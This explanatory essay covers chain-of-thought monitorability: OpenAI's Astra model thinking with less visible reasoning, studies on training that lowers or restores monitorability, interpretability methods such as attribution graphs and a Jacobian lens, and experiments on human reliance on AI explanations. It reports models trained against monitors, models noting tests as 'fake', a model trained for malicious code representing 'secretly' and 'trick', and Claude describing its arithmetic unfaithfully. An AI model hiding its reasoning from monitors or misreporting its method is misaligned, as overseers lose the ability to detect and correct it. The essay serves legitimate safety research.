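The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew public attention to Astra's architecture in September, reporting that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said the same day that it would deploy its new model with additional monitoring of the chain of thought.

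Understanding AI identifies the technique as recurrent depth. It cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if Fable succeeded on 10% of such tasks, 8.6 times its odds would mean a success rate of about 49%. Understanding AI attributes the change partly to looping, but adds that smarter models may simply write less down.

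Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the simplified calculation above, doubling the depth halves the number of tokens a model has to write, so a hard problem would still require a written chain of thought. But a better-trained network can do more with the same number of sequential operations, so Astra could stay within that limit and still solve many problems silently that GPT-4 could not. Pachocki also said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability.

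Many of the critics worried more about what would come next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that looping had not necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard.

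Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had written the original warning together. Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI did report the change in Astra, so the remaining disagreement was about whether a developer should go ahead after finding such a change.

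Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote that paper. In an open letter, they argued that companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while still relying on it for safety. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising these concerns. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Understanding AI reports both accounts without settling which is right.

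### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) appeared on 10 November, with both Pachocki and Korbak among its authors. Inc. Russia reports that it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two things they could measure:

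- no-CoT capability, which is how well a model reasons when it does not write a chain of thought;
- CoT controllability, which is how far a model can control what its chain of thought looks like.

Some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The architecture finding supports the critics' view of the direction in which such changes push, whereas Pachocki's answer was about how far OpenAI had gone.

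OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability measures how much reasoning a model could leave out, which may be more than it actually omits, and a model that can change its reasoning when asked may never do so unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors, and that the researchers do not treat such control as proof of deliberate deception. OpenAI still concludes from the two measures together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

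The result for reinforcement learning contrasts with earlier work by OpenAI. That work found that larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but that this control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with longer reasoning. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the kind of training.

The decline appears to have continued after Astra. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring was again less effective in some tests, though monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular kinds of sabotage. Kaplan also thinks monitoring can remain useful for detecting specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers strengthen the monitoring models as the monitored models improve.

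### Training that raised monitorability

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on tasks with checkable answers. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, so the training did not directly encourage informative reasoning. They measured monitorability mostly with hint tests, using Guan and colleagues' score.

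The table shows the average change in that score for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions. In instruction-following tasks, a model must meet stated constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | +0.15 | +0.09 |
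| The same without instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 training steps. The figures for that period may be somewhat too high, because they use the best result, which random variation can inflate. After training only on science, however, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code.

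Instruction-following tasks helped even when they came last. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.542 after training on the other tasks, and 0.639 with a final stage of instruction following. The smaller model's score rose from 0.420 to 0.566. But the models with the extra stage trained for 1,200 steps rather than 800, so some of the difference may come from the additional training.

Xiong and colleagues attributed the gains to the models giving more predictable responses and paying more attention to the prompt, which is where a hint appears. They did not attribute them to answers depending more on the written reasoning. A model could therefore become better at mentioning hints without its reasoning becoming more faithful in other respects. Models that improved at the tasks did not reliably become more monitorable, and monitorability scores were lower on harder questions. The lower scores cast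 some doubt on the hope that difficult problems will force models to reveal how they solve them.

Another approach rewards informative reasoning directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of a model's programs cheat on their tests. Before reading the model's reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given program cheats. If the reasoning always reveals whether the program cheats, it provides one bit of information, and if it looks the same either way, it provides none.

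Monitoring requires some mutual information between the reasoning and the output, but this is not sufficient. The monitor may be unable to extract the information from the text, which Anwar and colleagues call an information gap. It may also use what it finds poorly, for example by setting its threshold for suspicion too high, which they call elicitation error.

In December, Bakker and Anwar reported on an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training uses no labelled examples of misconduct and no monitor, so it doesn't encourage the model to write whatever a particular checker likes. It improved monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning, which were one that had learned to compress its reasoning, one that had been trained against a monitor, and the model trained on synthetic documents. In models that had not been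 degraded, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

These results show that some losses are reversible, but they come from test models whose degradation had known causes. Astra's decline probably has several causes, and rewarding informative text does not remove a network's ability to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. A model could also earn the reward by stating the answer in its chain of thought, which is highly informative about the output but does not show how the model reached it.

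*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes reducing silent computation by teaching models to stop early, before information has passed through every layer, when the next token is easy to predict. With less computation available inside the network, the model should have to write down more of its reasoning. This is the opposite of looping, and it would give up some of the savings that make looping attractive, because the model would have to produce more text. The idea's developers were still looking for collaborators when they published it.

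## Can interpretability reveal the method a network uses?

When a model leaves steps out of its written reasoning, researchers can look for them inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computation from its internal numbers. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

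A researcher has to describe a network's internal numbers as steps that a person can follow, then show that the network really takes those steps. Access to the numbers alone is not enough, as DeepMind's fruitless search for a bug in AlphaGo showed. The usual test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes one part of the network and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. Behavioural tests of faithfulness, such as planting a hint, change only the model's input text.

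### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete descriptions of a network's method is for a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 equals 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Their network added numbers modulo 113, so there were 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

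A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead learned to add by rotation. To add modulo 7 this way, mark seven equally spaced points on a circle, numbered 0 to 6, and turn a seventh of the circle for each unit, starting from 0. Adding 5 and 4 takes nine sevenths of a turn, which is one full turn plus two sevenths, so the rotation ends at point 2.

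The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 5 and 4, the angles are five sevenths and four sevenths of a turn. The formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of two sevenths of a turn. A similar formula gives the sine.

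The network then scores every possible answer *c* by turning back *c* units and taking the cosine of the angle that remains:

score(*c*) = cos(2π(5 + 4 − *c*)/7)

If *c* is 2, a full turn remains and the score is 1, the highest possible. If *c* is 1 or 3, the rotation stops one point away from the start and the score is about 0.62.

A lead of 0.38 is large, but modulo 113 the points are so close together that the wrong answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies. Modulo 7, each unit is two sevenths of a turn at frequency 2, instead of one seventh, and three sevenths at frequency 3. The right answer returns to the start every time, while a wrong answer lands at a different point for each frequency.

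| Possible answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With all three frequencies, the lead grows from 0.38 to 3.5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

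### Removing frequencies from the network

Nanda and colleagues noticed the method because the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single frequency. To check that the waves mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of those neurons with the formula. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change.

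Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger. Removing any one of the others did no harm, and removing all of the others at once reduced the error by 70%, so they had been contributing mostly noise. Erasing the part of the signal that carries the five frequencies from the neurons to the output made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

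This is good evidence that the account is faithful, though it is an approximation, since the five frequencies explain only 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The method is also valid. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can return exactly to the start at any of these frequencies, so the right answer always has the highest total. But nobody needed the account to validate the network's answers, because a short program could check all 12,769 of them.

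The network memorised its training examples early on and gave poor answers to new ones for a long time, then improved suddenly. Looking inside it showed that the rotation method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data and was in place by about 9,400, before the sudden improvement. Testing the network on new pairs after 9,000 passes would have shown little sign of the method.

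The analysis took a lot of work for such a small network. The network had a little over 200,000 parameters, going by the dimensions in the paper, whereas a language model can have more than a hundred billion. Nanda interpreted the main network's weights himself, and the paper acknowledges "significant amounts of manual effort".

### Another network may use another method

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks of different depths and with different prime numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. One simple type of network used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. The paper looks for a single abstract algorithm behind these variations. Even if one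 exists, an auditor who understands a network would still have to check whether a retrained version works the same way.

A method may also look incomprehensible because the researcher has described it badly. Earlier researchers found that networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the tool suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition.

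The conversion works because, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so 5 × 4 equals 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 27, or 6 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 20 is 6 more than 14. The network only has to add the exponents, and it can do that by rotation. So a network may have an intelligible method even when a researcher fails to find one.

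### How to draw an attribution graph

Language models are much harder to analyse, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers have dealt with this by building a second, more readable version of the model and tracing the computation there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to produce the resulting map, which they call an attribution graph:

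1. The researchers train a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. It consists of features, which are artificial units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or "ends in 9". Training penalises the substitute for failing to reproduce the original output and for using too many features at once. The original model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.
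2. For one particular prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. They also add error nodes, which make up the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce the original. If part of the model should output 10 and the features give 8, the error node supplies the missing 2.
3. They calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature.
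4. A program removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. The researchers label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, then group related features by hand.

Even after the fourth step, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The simple diagrams that most readers see come from the last step and depend on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together.

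Error nodes make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's for the chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not prove the two models work the same way. An error node can correct a difference of any size, and nobody can interpret its contents. Without error nodes, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

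The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, and Claude answered Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path was only part of the explanation.

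### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the graph adds approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Every step is correct, but the researchers found no such procedure in the graph, so the trail is valid but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that left it unable to describe the method it had learned.

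Carrying the 1 could have been part of the calculation if Claude had written out its steps before answering. The researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so Claude's explanation came too late to affect it.

The last-digit feature was also active on other texts. One cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the calculation is again 36 + 59, and the same feature helps Claude predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence than the graph alone, because they changed the original model and got the error they expected.

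A dispatcher or a doctor would want to know whether such a method is sound. An exact last digit and a rough total are enough to identify a sum if the rough total is less than 5 away from the truth. For 36 + 59, it was 3 away. If it had been 102, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 105, which is 10 too high. One graph cannot show how often the estimate is that far off, but anyone could find out by asking Claude to add every pair of two-digit numbers. The graph revealed part of the method and showed that a description of it was false, and ordinary arithmetic confirmed the answer.

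### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is their own impression, not a formal test result, but they had good reason to want the method to work, so it is probably not too low.

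Some of the failures occur because the method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it records what information moved between tokens but not why. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", an important interaction seems to work by changing where the model directs its attention, which the graph cannot show. An auditor cannot tell whether the missing part of an explanation contains a mistake.

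Attribution graphs are a poor substitute for certificates because a researcher who approves one has examined only some of the steps, in an imperfect copy of the model. The graphs are more useful for testing a specific suspicion. Lindsey and colleagues propose that tracing could help doctors decide how far to trust a model's diagnosis, and that it should lower their trust where appropriate. Their medical example has textbook symptoms, so it shows only that the technique can work on a simple case.

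The work also differs from checking a proof. Training the replacement model takes a lot of resources at the start, but researchers can then use it on many prompts. Somebody still has to interpret each new graph, and the Anthropic team warns that its software for exploring the graphs takes time to learn. A company that wanted to audit thousands of decisions a day this way would need far more specialists than it is likely to find.

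### Words the model has not written

A newer technique reduces some of that labour by translating a model's internal activity directly into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced it in July 2026. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), calls it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how a small change in each input to a calculation affects each output.

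The researchers take the model's internal state at a chosen layer and calculate how a small change there would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. They average the result over a thousand prompts to separate what an internal state generally tends to make the model output from what happens to follow in one sentence. The resulting lens produces a ranked list of words for a new state. Nobody has to label these words by hand, but a person still has to decide what they mean in context.

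In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but as it did, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which fit its progress through the task and appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the lens showed Claude detecting a bug in some code and identifying a protein's function from its sequence.

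Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed these word-like representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex silent reasoning. They compare the representations to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, many separate processes in the brain share a small amount of information, and a person can report only what is shared. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

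The most valuable results for an auditor concern what is missing from the model's output. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the model, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". This could help auditors detect misbehaviour that monitors of written reasoning miss. However, a model trained to misbehave is easier to interpret than one whose faults are unknown.

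The lens is less suited to discovering an unfamiliar method. It can show that a model is representing Texas, but a list of words does not explain how one item leads to the next. In its basic form, it also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it cannot detect most of the model's features. There is no common word for "the sum of the two angles at frequency 42", so a calculation like that of Nanda's network might not appear in the list at all.

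Some outsiders have begun to examine the work. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* is a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists known for developing the workspace theory, written after several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's authors. Anthropic was still revising its paper, partly in response to their questions, so the commentary resembles peer review more than an independent test. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model that other people can use to repeat it.

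### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

A different approach is to teach people the machine's ideas. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. So AlphaZero has some cognitive congruence with chess players, although nobody designed it to.

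Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have, and cited move 37 as an example of what they hoped to find. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, so that a chess position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction.

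They found such directions using the search that AlphaZero performs before each move, which produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it gives the pieces more freedom, for example, positions in that line should have more of the corresponding concept than positions in the rejected lines. The researchers looked for the simplest direction that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones. Suppose three internal numbers are 3, 1 and 2 in a preferred position and 1, 1 and 2 in a rejected one. Only the first number differs, so a direction that uses just that number is enough. In practice, they required the direction to separate the lines at many points along them. A direction could also represent something that AlphaZero avoided.

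Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also tried training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

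The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The filter kept a concept only if it could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

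An idea that passes the novelty filter is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in the human ones, but it may not be new to people. A grandmaster might understand a plan but rarely have a reason to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective and chose this measure to avoid arguing over descriptions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists one player rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, without names or descriptions.

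The grandmasters first chose moves in about four positions for each concept. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
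| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. This standard error looks too low, because whole-puzzle gains that fit this pattern of rises and falls would give at least 0.3 by the usual formula. An average gain of 0.85 would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

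The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The random positions were a comparison only for the AI student. The human players might have improved because they learned the concepts, or because an hour with AlphaZero's games reminded them to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players of this standard already look for such moves. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same final test would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, so they did not deliberately put easier ones in the final test, but with four puzzles per concept the difficulty could still have differed by chance.

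Some players may also have learned more than their scores show. In their written comments after the teaching stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so they had apparently learned to recognize the idea but not to prefer it.

In one of the successful examples, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only apparent change is the pawn's position, but this exposes Black's king and allows White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever. The player had found none of AlphaZero's moves before, but then found two of four on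 new positions illustrating this concept.

The grandmaster could judge the bishop move by playing through the continuations, which are much like a partial certificate for someone skilled enough to check them. This validated the move as far as a strong player could see, but did less to validate the account of AlphaZero's method. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers strengthened some known human concepts inside the network and found that it then solved more puzzles on those themes, so those concepts did influence its moves. They do not report the same test for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

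They also found the new concepts hard to put into words. They describe the concept behind the bishop move as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, which would not help many players find the move. They concede that it may not be clear what the concept's examples have in common. The grandmasters still learned from the examples, much as doctors in Clancey's interviews could follow rules they struggled to justify.

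Here the people learned to think a little more like the machine, which reverses the usual way of achieving cognitive congruence. It also took an unusual amount of expert time. Each grandmaster worked through at least 36 difficult positions, counting repeats, and the researchers suspect that more time would have produced deeper insights. Few other fields have a machine so clearly better than the experts, or an exact record of the options it rejected. The puzzles are public, so someone could run the missing control experiment, but nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the extraction because the company has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

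## Do people who see the reasoning catch more errors?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves wanted to learn from a stronger player, but most people who read a machine's reasoning only want to know whether to accept its answer. To find out whether the reasoning helps, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, show some of them an explanation as well, and compare which answers each group accepts.

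### Measuring reliance

Many studies measure how much people trust an adviser or how much of its advice they accept. Neither measure shows whether people have become better at judging the advice. Suppose an adviser answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One group sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
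| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 50 points | 27.5 points |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 84 | 84 |

The second group accepts 92 answers instead of 80, and its members would probably report more trust. But they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates for the two has nearly halved. The total number of correct decisions doesn't change, because they accept six more right answers and six more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the harm rises from 88 units to 142.

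Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a study has to report both rates. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging decisions by their outcomes. Two people may submit identical loan applications and get the same recommendation, and then one may repay the loan while the other defaults. Accepting the recommendation would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. That is a fairer standard for a single decision about an uncertain future. In most of the experiments below, though, a correct answer already existed when the person decided, so both rates are still informative.

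A person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can recognise every mistake made by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Although both rely on the AI perfectly, its help raises one person's accuracy only from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to measure how well the person and the AI do together. The usual goal is complementary performance, meaning a better result than either achieves alone.

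### Advisers no better than the people they advise

Most of the early studies in which explanations seemed to improve decisions used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often, including blind faith, would have raised their score.

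Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each group after screening. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

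On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, more than either alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks had the same result.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books themselves, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

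The researchers also tested an adaptive format, which gave arguments for two answers when the AI was unsure and for one when it was confident. This made people less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but it did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of those who saw the adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

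### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people don't read explanations carefully. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a remedy called "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think for themselves, such as a wait before the explanation appears. According to the summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), these features made people accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to measure success by reported trust.

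Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people might be choosing sensibly when they skipped an explanation. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone. For example, someone who can solve a small maze in ten seconds gains little by tracing the AI's suggested path in eight. If a larger maze would take them two minutes to solve, the suggested path saves a lot of work and is worth checking.

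In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. With easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often whether or not they saw an explanation. With harder mazes, those who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

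These results suggest that people rely too much on machine answers partly because checking them takes effort. A designer can reduce that effort by improving the explanation, without making anyone wait.

### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, someone who is told that a maze has an exit must either believe it or solve the maze. If they are also given a highlighted path, which Fok and Weld compare to a certificate, they can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

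On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The weights of a large linear model faithfully show how it reached its answer, but nobody could use them to confirm that the answer is right. An unfaithful justification can make that check possible, as in the 16/64 example. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model.

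An explanation that people can check may still answer only part of the question. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to answer it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Their main evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from published studies. They judge that the explanation enabled verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

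The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification when the studies' results were already public. Their choices are also debatable, because they classify written justifications as verifiable for trivia questions but not for the law school questions, although a careful reader can check a logical argument. The maze studies are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty of checking and predicted the effect in advance. These studies also show that verifiability is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, so a path that covers 90% of the route would probably still help.

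An explanation can expose an error even if it doesn't make the answer checkable. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps overall. An AI often gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer. If it gives a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, the doctor may reject the diagnosis or have to start over.

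### Showing people a model's reasoning

Fok and Weld wrote before reasoning models became common, and most of the explanations they reviewed were highlighted words or lists of important factors. A chain of thought gives readers many more steps to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing one helps people who would struggle to solve the problem themselves.

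The participants were high school graduates, and each received eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the question.

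| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

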